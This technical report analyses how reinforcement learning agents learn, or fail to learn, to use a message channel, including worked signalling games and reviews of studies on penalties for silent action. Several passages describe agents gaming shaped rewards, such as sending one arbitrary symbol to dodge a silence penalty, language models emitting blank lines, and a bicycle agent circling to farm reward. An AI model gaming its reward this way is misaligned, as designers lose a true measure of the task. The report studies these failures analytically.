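# Shortcut solutions in emergent communication between reinforcement learning agents

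## How agents learn to use a message channel, and why they often do not

Emergent communication is the branch of machine learning that studies how artificial agents learning a task together can develop a code for exchanging information. Each agent learns by reinforcement, trying actions, receiving numerical rewards, and shifting towards the actions that earned more. The agents also have a message channel, a set of symbols they can send to each other. A symbol affects the world only by changing what the receiving agent does. The symbols have no meaning at the start, and any meaning they acquire comes from the reward.

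Agents often leave a message channel unused, even in tasks where a working code would raise the reward several times over. One response is to add a reward term that penalizes agents for acting, or for letting a partner act, before anyone has sent a message. This report calls the term a penalty for unsignalled action, since the field has no settled name for it, and direct evidence about it is thin. Such a penalty may well get agents to send messages, but it does not by itself give the messages any content.

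### Two agents, one reward

In the simplest case, a sender observes something that a receiver needs to know, the receiver acts, and both get the same reward. Foerster, Assael and colleagues point out in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2016) that agents have an incentive to communicate only when there are several of them and each sees just part of the situation. Wittner's review of 29 publications, *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), likewise gives partial observation as a main reason for building a channel.

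The general form of the problem is a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process. The world is in some state. At every time step each agent gets a private, incomplete observation of that state, together with the messages its partners sent one step earlier, and then picks an action and a message. The actions move the world to its next state and produce a reward that all the agents share. The messages do neither. Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019), in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, write the agents' aim as finding the action policies π_A and message policies π_M that maximise

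J(π_A, π_M) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ]

where E stands for the expected value, r₁, r₂ and so on are the shared rewards at successive steps, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule that turns everything an agent has observed, done and received so far into probabilities for its next choice. Nothing in the expression rewards a message as such. A message can raise J only if somebody acts differently because of it.

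### The signalling game

The smallest problem of this kind is the signalling game, which the philosopher David Lewis introduced in 1969 to explain how a convention can hold between two parties even though its content is arbitrary. *Models of symbol emergence in communication* (Zubek, Korbak and Raczaszek-Leonardi, 2023) treats most recent models of emergent communication as extensions of this game. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (Freeborn, 2025) describes a version with two equally likely states, s0 and s1, two messages, m0 and m1, and two actions, a0 and a1. The sender sees the state and sends a message. The receiver sees only the message and chooses an action. Both get 1 if the action matches the state (a0 in s0, a1 in s1) and 0 otherwise.

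Each player has four fixed rules to choose from, which makes sixteen pairings with these average rewards:

| Sender's rule | Receiver: a0 after m0, a1 after m1 | Receiver: a1 after m0, a0 after m1 | Receiver: always a0 | Receiver: always a1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m0 in s0, m1 in s1 | 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| m1 in s0, m0 in s1 | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| always m0 | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| always m1 | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |

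Two pairings earn the full reward, one for each possible code, and the game favours neither code. Two earn nothing because the players use opposite codes. The remaining twelve earn ½, the best score the pair could reach without messages (the no-channel baseline).

Agents in training choose with probabilities rather than by fixed rules, and a single formula covers that case too. Let c (for code) be the probability of m0 in s0 minus the probability of m0 in s1. Let h (for heed) be the probability of a0 after m0 minus the probability of a0 after m1. Both run from −1 to 1. Since the state can influence the action only through the message, the expected reward works out as

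R = ½ + ½ch

When a pair shares a code, c and h are both 1 or both −1, and the pair earns 1. If either c or h is 0, the pair earns ½ regardless of the other value.

### Learning messages from reward

Reinforced inter-agent learning, which Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2016, is the simplest way to train a message policy because it treats messages as another kind of action. Each agent is a neural network with a memory. Its inputs are the agent's current observation, the partner's message, and the agent's own last action and message. From these it estimates the reward that will follow each available action and each available message. The agent usually chooses the options with the highest estimates, but picks at random 5 per cent of the time in these experiments so that it also tries neglected options. When the reward arrives, the training algorithm adds it to the best estimate for the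 next step and moves the estimate for the message sent towards that sum. A message that preceded a good outcome therefore becomes more likely the next time the sender is in a similar position.

The sender learns from the reward only whether things went well, not how the receiver interpreted the message or which other message would have worked better.

Differentiable inter-agent learning, from the same paper, supplies some of what is missing. During training, the sender's network passes a real number with added noise directly into the receiver's network instead of choosing a symbol. This joins the two networks into one continuous calculation, so the algorithm can work out how a slightly higher or lower number would have changed the receiver's prediction error and adjust the sender accordingly. After training, the agents round each number to 0 or 1, which makes the channel discrete. The method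 needs access to both networks at once. Lazaridou and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, observe that a continuous channel turns the system into a single large network; with discrete symbols and reward alone, each agent has to treat the other as part of its environment.

Reinforced inter-agent learning does worse than the differentiable method on harder tasks. Foerster and colleagues adapted a riddle in which prisoners enter a room one at a time and can communicate only by switching a light on or off. With three prisoners, both methods found an optimal strategy within 5,000 episodes. With four, reinforced inter-agent learning did no better than having no channel unless the agents shared a single set of network parameters. In another task, two agents had to name each other's handwritten digit after exchanging one bit per step. The differentiable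 method reached optimal performance on this task, while reinforced inter-agent learning failed.

This also helps explain why Wittner finds that agents with full message passing consistently outperform agents without a channel, despite the pessimistic results in this line of work. The learned methods in Wittner's full message passing category pass continuous messages during training, whereas the difficulty arises mainly when agents have to learn discrete messages from reward alone.

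### The joint exploration problem

The formula R = ½ + ½ch shows why learning to communicate is hard. If the sender makes its code a little more consistent, the reward rises by h/2 times the increase in c, which is zero if the receiver ignores messages (h = 0). If the receiver begins to heed messages, the reward rises by c/2 times the increase in h, which is zero if the messages are random (c = 0). Eccles and colleagues call this a joint exploration problem. The agents have to find matching halves of a code by chance at about the same time, though each explores on its own.

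A sender that starts sending useful messages before the receiver can interpret them may learn to stop. As Foerster and colleagues describe, if the receiver misinterprets a useful message, no reward follows, and training makes the sender less likely to send that message again. Their appendix gives a case in which the average learning signal is exactly zero. The sender holds a random bit s, the receiver holds a random bit t, and the receiver's binary action a gives both of them a reward of (−1)^(s+t+a), which is either +1 or −1. Until the agents share a code, the reward for every action averages 0 over the possible values of s, and so does the reward for every message. With the agents' reward estimates also at 0, the average correction is 0. Under the differentiable method, the corrections do not cancel, because the gradient depends on what the receiver saw and did in each episode.

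While messages are random, a receiver can do no better than ignore them, and while the receiver ignores them, the sender does as well with random messages as with any others. This pair of policies is therefore an equilibrium, since neither agent can gain by changing its own policy alone. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) makes the same point for games in general. If a game gains a channel for messages that don't directly affect payoffs, every equilibrium of the original game survives, with uninformative messages and receivers that ignore them. A training run that ends at the no-channel baseline may therefore have converged, but to an equilibrium in which the agents don't use the channel to communicate.

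How hard it is to leave depends on the task. In the signalling game, neither agent loses anything by drifting, and once chance has made c and h both slightly positive or both slightly negative, each agent gains by going further in the same direction. Freeborn describes the process using urns. The sender has an urn for each state, with balls labelled by message, and the receiver has an urn for each message, with balls labelled by action. Every urn starts with one ball of each kind. If the state is s0 and the agents happen to draw m0 and a0, both get the reward and each adds another ball of the kind it drew. The chance of m0 in s0 rises from ½ to ⅔, as does the chance of a0 after m0. *Reinforcement learning in signaling game* (Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès, 2011) reports a 2009 proof by Argiento and colleagues that this simple rule leads to a full code when there are two states, two messages and two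 actions. The 2011 paper also proves that in larger games, learning can settle permanently on a code in which several states share one message while another state has several messages of its own. One such code shown in the paper achieves 80 per cent of the best possible score.

Eccles and colleagues explain why communication is harder to learn in other tasks. If one action is clearly best without messages, a receiver should keep ignoring a sender whose messages are only slightly informative. For example, suppose s0 occurs 70 per cent of the time in the signalling game, so an uninformed receiver should always take a0. Suppose also that the sender emits m1 with probability ½ + e in s1 and ½ − e in s0. The receiver should answer m1 with a1 only if m1 makes s1 the likelier state, which requires 0.3(½ + e) > 0.7(½ − e), or e > 0.2. Below that threshold, acting on the message reduces the expected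 reward. The sender's behaviour must therefore become far from random before the receiver has any reason to respond, and until then the reward does nothing to move it in that direction. Entropy bonuses, which many training schemes use to keep agents exploring, push the sender back towards random behaviour.

Eccles and colleagues first tested a task in which the sender saw a picture of a handwritten digit and chose one of 20 symbols. The receiver saw the symbol and a second digit, and had to name the sum. Across 50 seeds (training runs with different random starting points), the agents never learned to communicate without extra help. Their final reward was 0.1, exactly the baseline without a channel. The researchers also computed how much each agent could gain from the channel given its partner's current policy, and both figures stayed low throughout. The argument about a single best action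 does not fit this task very well, because the ten sums open to the receiver are about equally likely. The learning signal was therefore probably too weak rather than adverse.

In the second task, Treasure Hunt, one agent could see the treasure but not reach it, and the other could reach it but had to search for it. Without added training losses, 28 per cent of 50 seeds beat the best score of agents without a channel. Adding losses that encourage signalling and listening raised this figure and the one for the first task considerably. Even then, agents often learned only a partial code, in which the sender reported on one tunnel and its partner had to search the rest. Agents in both tasks sent a symbol at every step, so they could not stay silent. The results concern disuse of a channel in general, and no agent was penalised for acting without signalling.

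Newer evidence also indicates that the failure occurs at the discovery stage. *Emergence, Not Bandwidth* (Chauhan and Bera, 2026) compared senders with two-bit messages in a task where a shared object partly coupled the agents' movements. An engineered sender scored 1.000, averaged over the middle half of runs. A learned sender scored 0.482, statistically indistinguishable from silence over 25 runs. When the learned run started with a receiver taken from an engineered run, it reached 0.857, compared with 0.562 from a cold start. Starting with a receiver that can already interpret a code removes one side of the joint learning problem, and the sender can then learn most of the rest. This comparison also tests learned against engineered codes, not the effect of penalties.

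### Signalling, listening and shortcuts

In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) define positive signalling and positive listening separately. An agent shows positive signalling if its messages depend statistically on what it observes or does. It shows positive listening if at least one message from another agent makes it behave differently than it would if the message were blank. In the signalling game, these conditions are c ≠ 0 and h ≠ 0. Lowe and colleagues concede that the definitions are very loose and that most agents will satisfy them to some degree, so it is more useful to measure that degree. *Emergent Language* (2024), a survey, extends positive listening to include a receiver that processes a message and then disregards it, which means that listening need not affect the reward.

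Signaling can occur without listening. Lowe and colleagues trained agents whose messages gave information about their own next action but had no effect on the partner. Agents that do both can still fail to coordinate. If a sender and receiver use opposite codes, they can signal and listen perfectly and still earn a reward of 0.

A shortcut solution is a policy that earns the reward without communicating the information the task was designed to require. In a plain failure to learn, the agents do not earn the reward either. For example, a pair whose agents ignore each other earns only ½ in the signalling game, which anyone who knows the no-channel baseline can recognize as failure. If the receiver can glimpse the state in a mirror, however, it earns 1 whatever the sender does, the same score as a pair with a perfect code.

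Whether a strategy counts as a shortcut can depend on the designer's goal. Lazaridou and Baroni describe a game in which the sender sees two photographs, one of them marked as the target, and sends a symbol to help the receiver pick the right one. Bouchacourt and Baroni repeated the experiment in 2018 and then tested the trained agents on patches of random noise, where they did nearly as well as on photographs. The messages carried information that the receiver used, probably comparisons of shallow visual properties. A designer who wanted the agents to develop words for dogs and cars would call this a shortcut, but it is a solution if the only goal was for the receiver to find the target.

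Penalties for silence give agents another way to collect reward without informing anyone. In *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026), an agent that stays silent for a whole episode receives a penalty of 0.05 at the end. This resembles the penalty for acting without signalling, but applies whether or not the agent acts. The agent can avoid it by sending one arbitrary symbol.

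## How acting without a signal is penalised

In its plainest form, a penalty for unsignalled action turns the reward at step t into

r′ₜ = rₜ − p·uₜ − c·nₜ

where rₜ is the task reward. The number uₜ is 1 if an agent acts at step t and nobody has sent a message before that action or together with it, and 0 otherwise, so p is the price of acting in silence. The number nₜ counts the messages that go out at step t, and c is the price of each one. (In the signalling game above, c stood for the sender's code; from here on it is a price.) A designer who only wants the agents to break their silence can set c to 0. A positive c is a message cost, and it pulls the other way: in *Over-communicate no more* (2022), a fixed charge per message made communication sparser but also harder to establish in the first place.

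Neither of the new terms depends on the content of a message. Replacing every message with a random symbol would leave uₜ and nₜ unchanged, and could lower rₜ only if the receiver had been using the messages. If a pair of agents already sends something at every step, p·uₜ is always 0, and they face the same joint exploration problem as without the penalty.

### Choices the formula leaves open

The formula leaves open which agent receives the penalty. If the sender does, it can avoid the penalty on its own by sending any symbol. A penalised receiver cannot make the sender send a symbol, so it can avoid the penalty on its own only by not acting. If the team shares the penalty, both agents' rewards drop when either one causes it, so each agent has to learn from a reward that partly depends on the other's choices.

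Designs also differ in what triggers the penalty. Some penalise silence itself, whether or not anyone acts. Penalising only action taken in silence is narrower, because agents that wait incur no penalty. *The Signaler-Responder Game* (Bhuckory and Krishnamachari, 2024) penalises the signaler whenever it has a need that nobody meets, even if it signalled and the responder ignored it. Each signal also carries its own penalty. In *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026), a language-model agent loses 0.10 if it leaves a request pending that it could have answered.

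Designers also have to decide how long a message counts. Under the definition of uₜ above, a single message at the first step covers every later action in the episode. A stricter rule could require a new message with each action. This would produce more messages, but many would be pointless if the sender had nothing new to report.

To penalise acting without a signal, the training program needs a test for silence. This is easy with abstract symbols, because the designer can reserve one symbol for silence and treat the rest as messages. It is harder with language. In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), where the models play a game of finding the impostor in a group, some of them learned to output blank lines on their turn to speak. A program that counted any output as a message would have counted these blank lines too.

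Silence can also be informative. If a sender uses a different symbol for each of two situations and sends nothing in a third, a receiver that knows the code can identify the third situation from the silence just as it identifies the others from their symbols. A penalty on silence penalises this code even though it works, but does not apply to messages that carry no information.

### A silence penalty in a coordination task

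Wu and Xiao's *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* fully describes such a penalty in use. The paper is mainly about whether agents come to communicate about their own states, and the penalty is a detail of the training set-up.

Two agents play episodes of ten steps, numbered 0 to 9. At the start of an episode, the environment gives each agent a private state (0, 1 or 2) and a context (a number from 0 to 5 during training), all independent of one another. An agent sees its own state only at step 0 and has to remember it. It never sees its partner's state. At every step it picks one of seven symbols, of which one stands for silence, and takes two actions, each of them a number from 0 to 2. One action has to fit the partner's state and the other its own. The correct action towards the partner is

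(partner's state + own context + time step) mod 3

where "mod 3" means the remainder after division by 3. If the partner's state is 2, the agent's context is 4 and the time step is 5, the sum is 11 and the correct action is 2. One step later the sum is 12 and the correct action is 0. The answer keeps moving, so an agent that always takes the same action is right only about a third of the time. The agent knows its own context and the time step. All it lacks is the partner's state, and a single symbol is enough to convey that. The rule for the other action is the same, with the agent's own state in place of the partner's.

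For most of training, an agent scores 1 at a step only if both of its actions are correct, and the two agents share the average of their scores. Without messages, an agent can get its own state right every time but has to guess its partner's, so the no-channel baseline is ⅓. Messages arrive one step late, so the first step is always a guess, and even agents with a perfect code can average at most (⅓ + 9)/10, or about 0.93. Over ten seeds, the trained agents averaged 0.900. When the experimenters replaced the incoming messages with silence, the same agents averaged 0.325, close to the baseline, so they had clearly learned to inform each other.

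Two penalties apply in addition to the task reward. The first is the 0.05 penalty for staying silent for a whole episode, which Wu and Xiao intend to discourage agents from never speaking. Each agent is penalised for its own silence, even though the agents share the task reward. Since both agents act at every step, a silent episode consists of ten unsignalled actions, and in that sense the penalty is for acting without a signal. However, it applies only if all ten actions are unsignalled. An agent can avoid it by sending one symbol, even with the tenth action, when the episode ends before the partner can see it.

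The second penalty applies to every symbol an agent sends other than silence. The environment plays each agent's last message back to it, sometimes replacing it with a random symbol, and the experimenters wanted to know whether hearing a garbled copy makes the agent speak again. Without the penalty, agents could speak at every step, and the experimenters couldn't tell whether the garbling had any effect.

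The silence penalty applies from beginning to end of training, while the speaking cost comes in late:

| Phase | Length in training updates | An agent's score at each step | Speaking cost per symbol | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12,000 to 18,000 | average of its two actions | 0 | each kind of action at least 85% correct, and symbol choice clearly less random than an even pick |
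| 2 | 4,000 to 8,000 | 1 only if both actions are correct | 0 | average score of at least 0.70 |
| 3 | 12,000 | as in phase 2 | rises from 0 to 0.005 | none (fixed length) |
| 4 | the rest of 60,000 | as in phase 2 | rises from 0.005 to 0.025 | end of training |

Pairs that miss a condition still move on when the phase reaches its maximum length. The conditions matter because an agent without messages gets the action towards its partner right only a third of the time, so a pair that passes the 85 per cent mark already has a working code before the penalty for speaking becomes large.

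The silence penalty has almost no effect until an agent is already close to permanent silence. If an agent picks silence with probability q at each step, independently of the other steps, its expected loss is 0.05 × q¹⁰ per episode. An untrained agent that chooses evenly among seven symbols has q = 1/7 and stays silent throughout about one episode in 282 million. Each update used 65,536 episodes, so this happens about once every 4,300 updates. The rate rises to one episode in 1,024 at q = ½ and to around one in three at about q = 0.9. The penalty can therefore keep a pair from settling into permanent silence, but it probably does little to help them start a code.

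The size of the penalty supports the same conclusion. Messages raised the average score by about 0.58 per step, or 5.8 per episode, so the 0.05 penalty for silence is less than one per cent of what a working code is worth. The task reward alone gives agents with a code enough reason to use it. But at the final speaking penalty, and leaving aside the slight discount on later rewards, an agent whose partner ignores it loses 0.05 by staying silent, 0.025 by sending one symbol, 0.05 by sending two and 0.25 by speaking at every step. It loses least by sending one symbol per episode, and it makes no difference which symbol.

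The task score is the only part of the reward that would distinguish that agent from one whose single symbol reported its state. The evidence that the messages carried information comes from tests after training, such as replacing messages with silence. The experiment also does not show what the silence penalty contributed, because Wu and Xiao's four main training conditions all use the same penalty and differ only in the feedback agents receive about past messages.

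### Paying a robot to call its partner

In *Evaluating the Transfer of Co-Evolved Communication from 2D to 3D Simulation*, Montes-Gonzalez (2026) penalises a robot for leaving its partner without a signal. Two simulated wheeled robots have to reach a patch of food. While one has arrived and the other is still on the way, the robot at the food gains 750 for each decision at which it signals and loses 2,500 for each decision at which it does not. The controller's other four actions are driving forwards, driving backwards, turning left and turning right, so a robot that does not signal is always driving or turning instead.

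The robots' neural networks are evolved rather than trained by reinforcement learning. Each network's settings stay fixed while the robot drives around. A genetic algorithm scores the networks by their total rewards and penalties, keeps the 10 best of 32 for each robot, and fills the remaining places with mixed and slightly altered copies of the better ones. A robot therefore doesn't learn from a penalty for silence during an episode; the penalty only makes its network less likely to be passed on. This means the study can suggest how penalties work in reinforcement learning only by analogy.

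The reward for signalling and the penalty for not signalling are small next to the reward for finishing, which is 3,000,000 if the two robots arrive close together and 30 per cent of that if they don't. If the first robot waits for 50 decisions, it gains 37,500 by signalling throughout and loses 125,000 by never signalling. The difference of 162,500 is about 5 per cent of the full finishing reward. Montes-Gonzalez made these auxiliary terms small on purpose, to steer the search without competing with the main goal, but they can still determine which of two networks survives when both finish equally often.

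The first robot could satisfy the term by signalling constantly, because the reward depends only on whether it signals and whether the second robot has arrived, not on how the second robot responds. If it signals at every decision from its arrival onwards, it receives every bonus and no penalty. The bonuses still outweigh the penalties as long as it signals at more than 77 per cent of decisions (2,500 divided by 3,250).

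The networks hardly had to evolve the behaviour. A fixed rule outside the network makes a robot at the food signal with probability 0.90, whatever the network would have chosen. A network that never chose to signal would still gain an average of 0.9 × 750 − 0.1 × 2,500 = 425 per decision, and selection could act only on the remaining tenth of decisions.

A sender that signals constantly in this set-up still conveys some information. The simulator opens the channel only when the sender is at the food and signalling, and it then gives the receiver a number that depends on the sender's direction and distance. A received signal therefore always means that the partner is at the food, and it indicates where. The designer built in that meaning, so the sender cannot signal falsely. The receiver may have no use for the information, however, because its inputs already include the direction of the food.

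A receiving robot earns a separate bonus of 20,000 for approaching a partner that is signalling from the food, provided its distance to the partner shrinks by more than its distance to the food. This condition rules out some cases in which the robot was driving to the food anyway. The bonus is closer to a check on positive listening than the sender's rewards are, but it still rewards movement that coincides with a signal, without comparing it with how the robot would have moved in silence.

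Montes-Gonzalez made that kind of comparison after evolution, by switching the signal off. Over 500 episodes, one robot succeeded 49.8 per cent of the time with the signal and 49.0 per cent without it. The other succeeded 71.2 per cent of the time with it and 73.4 per cent without. Neither difference is distinguishable from chance. The robots signalled, as the reward and the fixed rule required, but their success did not measurably depend on the signal.

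The signal may have helped more narrowly, by freeing stuck robots. In the longest episodes, a stuck robot got free at 12.2 per cent of decisions when it heard a signal and 1.5 per cent when it did not. Montes-Gonzalez concludes that the signal mainly helps with jams, which no reward for signalling requires. This comparison is weaker than the one with the signal switched off, because a robot hears a signal only once its partner has reached the food. The two sets of decisions therefore come from different moments and perhaps from layouts of different difficulty.

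*Behavioral Persistence and Incomplete Functional Transfer of Co-evolved Communication in Evolutionary Robotics* (Montes-Gonzalez, 2026) describes an earlier experiment that also gave the robots the direction of the food and a measure of how near it was. *The value of information and the emergence of communication* (Montes-Gonzalez, 2026) suggests that these inputs may explain why communication in that experiment needed extra support. It also warns that once bonuses or rules force robots to signal, it becomes hard to tell an evolved signal from one the designer imposed.

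Its own main experiment does not reward signalling, only the time that the robots spend on the food. The robots cannot sense the food until they drive over it. Each can send a one-bit signal, and the other can sense where it comes from. In three runs in a small arena, the robots spent 57 to 60 per cent of the time on the food, but they signalled differently. In one run, they signalled at 96 per cent of steps on the food and 1 per cent of steps off it. In another, they never signalled. In the third, they signalled almost constantly, at 99.8 per cent of steps off the food and 82.5 per cent of steps on it.

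That third run shows that near-constant signalling can be informative. When Montes-Gonzalez scrambled the direction from which the signals seemed to come, the score fell from 0.600 to 0.203, so the robots were using the signal to locate each other. In three further runs, which evolved in a larger arena, near-constant signalling scored only 0.229, compared with 0.387 for the silent run and 0.551 for the run in which a signal meant food. There was only one run of each kind, so the ranking could be partly due to chance. Still, a penalty for silence would have favoured the near-constant signallers over the silent pair, which spent far more time on the food.

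## What the penalty makes profitable, in a worked game

A small game, invented for this report, is enough to work out which behaviour is rewarded when unsignalled action is penalised.

The game has two equally likely states, and only the sender is sure to see which one holds. The sender either sends a message, which subtracts c from the payoff, or stays silent. The receiver then picks one of two actions or waits. The right action adds 1, the wrong one subtracts w, and waiting adds 0. Taking either action after silence subtracts p. The two agents share all gains and losses.

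The receiver's chance of picking the right action without using the message is q. It is ½ if the receiver knows nothing about the state and higher if the receiver has side information, up to 1 if it can see the state.

### Four ways to play

If the sender uses a different message for each state and the receiver knows the code, the receiver is always right and the pair earns 1 − c. A receiver that acts without using a message gains 1 with probability q and loses w with probability 1 − q, for an average of q − (1 − q)w. The pair also loses p if the sender was silent, or c if it sent an empty message. The numbers below use w = 1, c = 0.05 and p = 0.5.

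| Policy | Expected reward | q = 0.5 | q = 0.9 | q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informative message, then action | 1 − c | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Silent action | q − (1 − q)w − p | −0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Empty message, then action | q − (1 − q)w − c | −0.05 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Silent waiting | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Subtracting the third row from the first gives the advantage of an informative message over an empty one:

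(1 − c) − [q − (1 − q)w − c] = (1 − q)(1 + w)

The c term cancels because both policies incur it, and the penalty p does not appear because neither policy incurs it. Raising the penalty therefore does nothing to make content worth sending. It does increase the advantage of an empty message over silent action, which is p − c for any q and w.

Sending an informative message earns (1 − q)(1 + w) + p − c more than acting silently. In this comparison, the penalty has the same effect as reducing the deduction for sending a message, c, by p, and this applies equally to empty messages.

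At q = 0.9, a pair that has been acting in silence gains 0.45 as soon as the sender emits any symbol. The receiver doesn't have to change anything, so the agents face no joint exploration problem. Making the message informative adds only another 0.2. Suppose the message is right with probability a, and its errors are independent of the receiver's. When the message contradicts the receiver's own evidence, the receiver should follow the message only if a is above 0.9. A code that is right 80 per cent of the time therefore adds nothing to the reward, and the whole gain of 0.2 comes as a rises from 0.9 to 1.

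At q = 1 the receiver already knows the state, so a message can't improve its action. Without the penalty, the best policy would be to act silently, which would earn 1. With the penalty, acting silently earns 0.5, and the pair does best by sending any symbol, which earns 0.95. The agents therefore lose 0.05 by sending a message that changes nothing. Messages are also wasteful at any q above 0.975, because the value of the information, 2(1 − q), is then less than the 0.05 deducted for sending one.

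### Why waiting wins before there is a code

At q = ½ an informative message is worth far more than anything else, but the 0.95 in the table is available only to a pair that already has a code. Let k measure how far the sender's message depends on the state, and h how far the receiver's action depends on the message. (In the signalling game, k was written c.) A receiver that acts on messages is then right with probability ½ + ½kh, and with w = 1 the pair earns

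kh − c

This is better than waiting only if kh is above 0.05. If k and h have both reached 0.2, kh is 0.04 and the pair still loses 0.01 per round. A larger penalty for mistakes raises this threshold, to 0.525 when w = 3.

Untrained agents have a kh near 0, so acting loses 0.05 on average after a message and 0.5 after silence, and the receiver learns to wait. Each message then lowers the reward by 0.05 and has no benefit, so the sender learns to be silent. This is an equilibrium, and the penalty makes it more stable, because without it acting after silence at q = ½ would average 0, the same as waiting.

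If the rules do not allow waiting, the penalty looks better. Before a code exists, the agents then choose between −0.5 for acting silently and −0.05 for sending an empty message, so the sender keeps sending symbols, which gives the receiver something to learn from. This is probably the best argument for the penalty, though it does not solve the joint exploration problem.

Lőrincz, Gyenes and colleagues analysed almost the same game, with w = 1 and no penalty for silence, in *Mind model seems necessary for the emergence of communication*. In their version the sender speaks with probability α at a price c_A, and the receiver listens with probability β at a price c_B. Unless the sender speaks and the receiver listens, the receiver guesses and averages 0. The expected rewards are

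sender: α(βkh − c_A)  receiver: β(αkh − c_B)

(The paper prints an extra factor of 2 before kh, which rewards of +1 and −1 do not produce.) While kh is near 0, both brackets are negative, and each agent does better by using the channel less. Meanwhile, k and h can only drift at random, and the agents may have stopped using the channel before k and h drift far enough to be useful.

In the simulations, α and β started at 0.75, and k and h started between −0.2 and 0.2. At those values βkh is at most 0.03, so any penalty above that gives the sender a reason to speak less from the first round. Agents that did not model each other agreed on a code less often as the penalty rose. Agents that could see their partner's rewards and work out its best reply did much better, and in some set-ups they succeeded in every run. When both agents reasoned two steps ahead, however, only about half the runs succeeded.

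If a penalty deducts p from the sender's reward for each unsignalled action, it applies in every silent round, because the receiver always guesses. The sender's bracket then becomes βkh − c_A + p, which is positive from the start when p is larger than c_A, so the sender has a reason to keep speaking even without a code. The receiver's bracket is still negative while kh is near 0, so the receiver still learns to stop listening.

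### The signaler-responder game

Bhuckory and Krishnamachari analysed and simulated a game with related penalties. The signaler has a need in only some rounds. It has four strategies: never signal, always signal, signal only when it has a need, and signal only when it does not. The responder either ignores signals or responds to them. It cannot act without a signal, so there is no unsignalled action to penalise.

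Capital letters keep the quantities apart from those of the worked game. N is the probability of a need. R is the reward that each agent gets when the signaler signals a need and the responder responds. U is the signaler's cost for an unmet need, T the responder's cost for a trip, and C the signaler's cost for a signal. The average payoffs, signaler first, are:

| Signaler's strategy | Responder ignores signals | Responder responds |
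|---|---|---|
| Never signal | −NU, 0 | −NU, 0 |
| Always signal | −C − NU, 0 | NR − C, NR − T |
| Signal when there is a need | −NC − NU, 0 | N(R − C), N(R − T) |
| Signal when there is no need | −(1 − N)C − NU, 0 | −(1 − N)C − NU, −(1 − N)T |

For any values of C, R, U and T, there is an equilibrium in which the signaler never signals and the responder ignores signals. There is an equilibrium in which the signaler signals a need and the responder responds if C ≤ R + U and T ≤ R, meaning that neither agent loses by doing so. If C ≥ R + U, there is also an equilibrium in which the signaler never signals even though the responder would respond.

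The other equilibria exist only if signals are free. In that case, a signaler that always signals gets a response if T ≤ NR and is ignored if T ≥ NR. A signaler that signals only when there is a need is ignored if T ≥ R. If it signals only when there is no need, ignoring the signals is always an equilibrium, but responding to them never is.

The loss from an unmet need, U, appears in these conditions only as an addition to R, where it raises the largest C at which the signaler is willing to signal. It cannot remove the silent equilibrium, since a signaler with an unresponsive partner loses U whether it signals or not. It can still help the agents leave that equilibrium. By the payoffs above, signaling a need is worthwhile if the signaler thinks the chance of a response is greater than C/(R + U). In the default setting, with R = 1 and C = U = 0.5, that threshold is one third, compared with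 one half without U.

The agents learned by Thompson sampling. Each kept a probability distribution over what it did not know, such as the chance that its partner would respond. In each round it drew a random value from that distribution, played the best strategy for that value, and updated the distribution with what it saw. The responder makes a trip only if the drawn probability that a signal indicates a need exceeds T/R, which is 0.8 by default. Its starting distribution centres on one half, but about one initial draw in ten exceeds 0.8, so it makes occasional trips at first.

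With R = 1 and U = 0.5 throughout, up to 20,000 rounds of learning led to these outcomes:

| C | T | N | Signaler | Responder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | signals when there is a need | responds |
| 2 | 2 | 0.8 | never signals | does not respond |
| 0 | 2 | 0.8 | always signals or signals a need, half the time each | ignores |
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | same mixture | responds |
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.1 | same mixture | ignores |

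In further runs, the payoffs changed every 10,000 rounds, and the agents adapted slowly until the experimenters reset the agents' beliefs at each change.

Bhuckory and Krishnamachari conclude that the agents reach efficient equilibria when several are available. The last row of the table does not fit that conclusion. At those values, it is also an equilibrium for the signaler to signal only when there is a need and for the responder to respond to signals. This would give the signaler 0.1 and the responder 0.02 per round, but the agents ended up with −0.05 and 0. The signaler lost nothing by signalling without a need, so it chose at random whether to do so. Only about 18 per cent of its signals then indicated a need, far below the 80 per cent required to make a trip worthwhile.

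A small penalty for each message would have broken the tie in favour of the informative strategy, but a penalty for silence would break it the other way. If each silent round reduced the signaler's reward more than a signal did, the signaler would do best by always signalling, whatever the responder did, and with N = 0.1 the responder would do best by ignoring the signal. The penalty would destroy a code in which silence means "no need". If the penalty applied only to silence during a need, the signaler would signal exactly when it had one, and a responder with T < R would respond. But the training program would then need access to information about the need, and the designer would have decided what the signal means by choosing when to apply the penalty.

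The game is also much easier than learning a code from scratch. The agents know all the rewards and costs, and "signal when there is a need" is already one of the signaler's strategies. Success under the default values is therefore weak evidence about neural networks that begin with arbitrary symbols.

### What reward shaping guarantees

Reward shaping, which adds rewards to guide learning, has a history of going wrong. In lecture slides titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) recalls a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles near the starting point. Klassen's simplified version subtracts 1 for each step and adds 3 for each step in the right direction. The agent therefore gains 2 for a step forwards and loses 1 for a step back,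 so it gains 1 each time it steps forwards and back.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of added reward that avoids this. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

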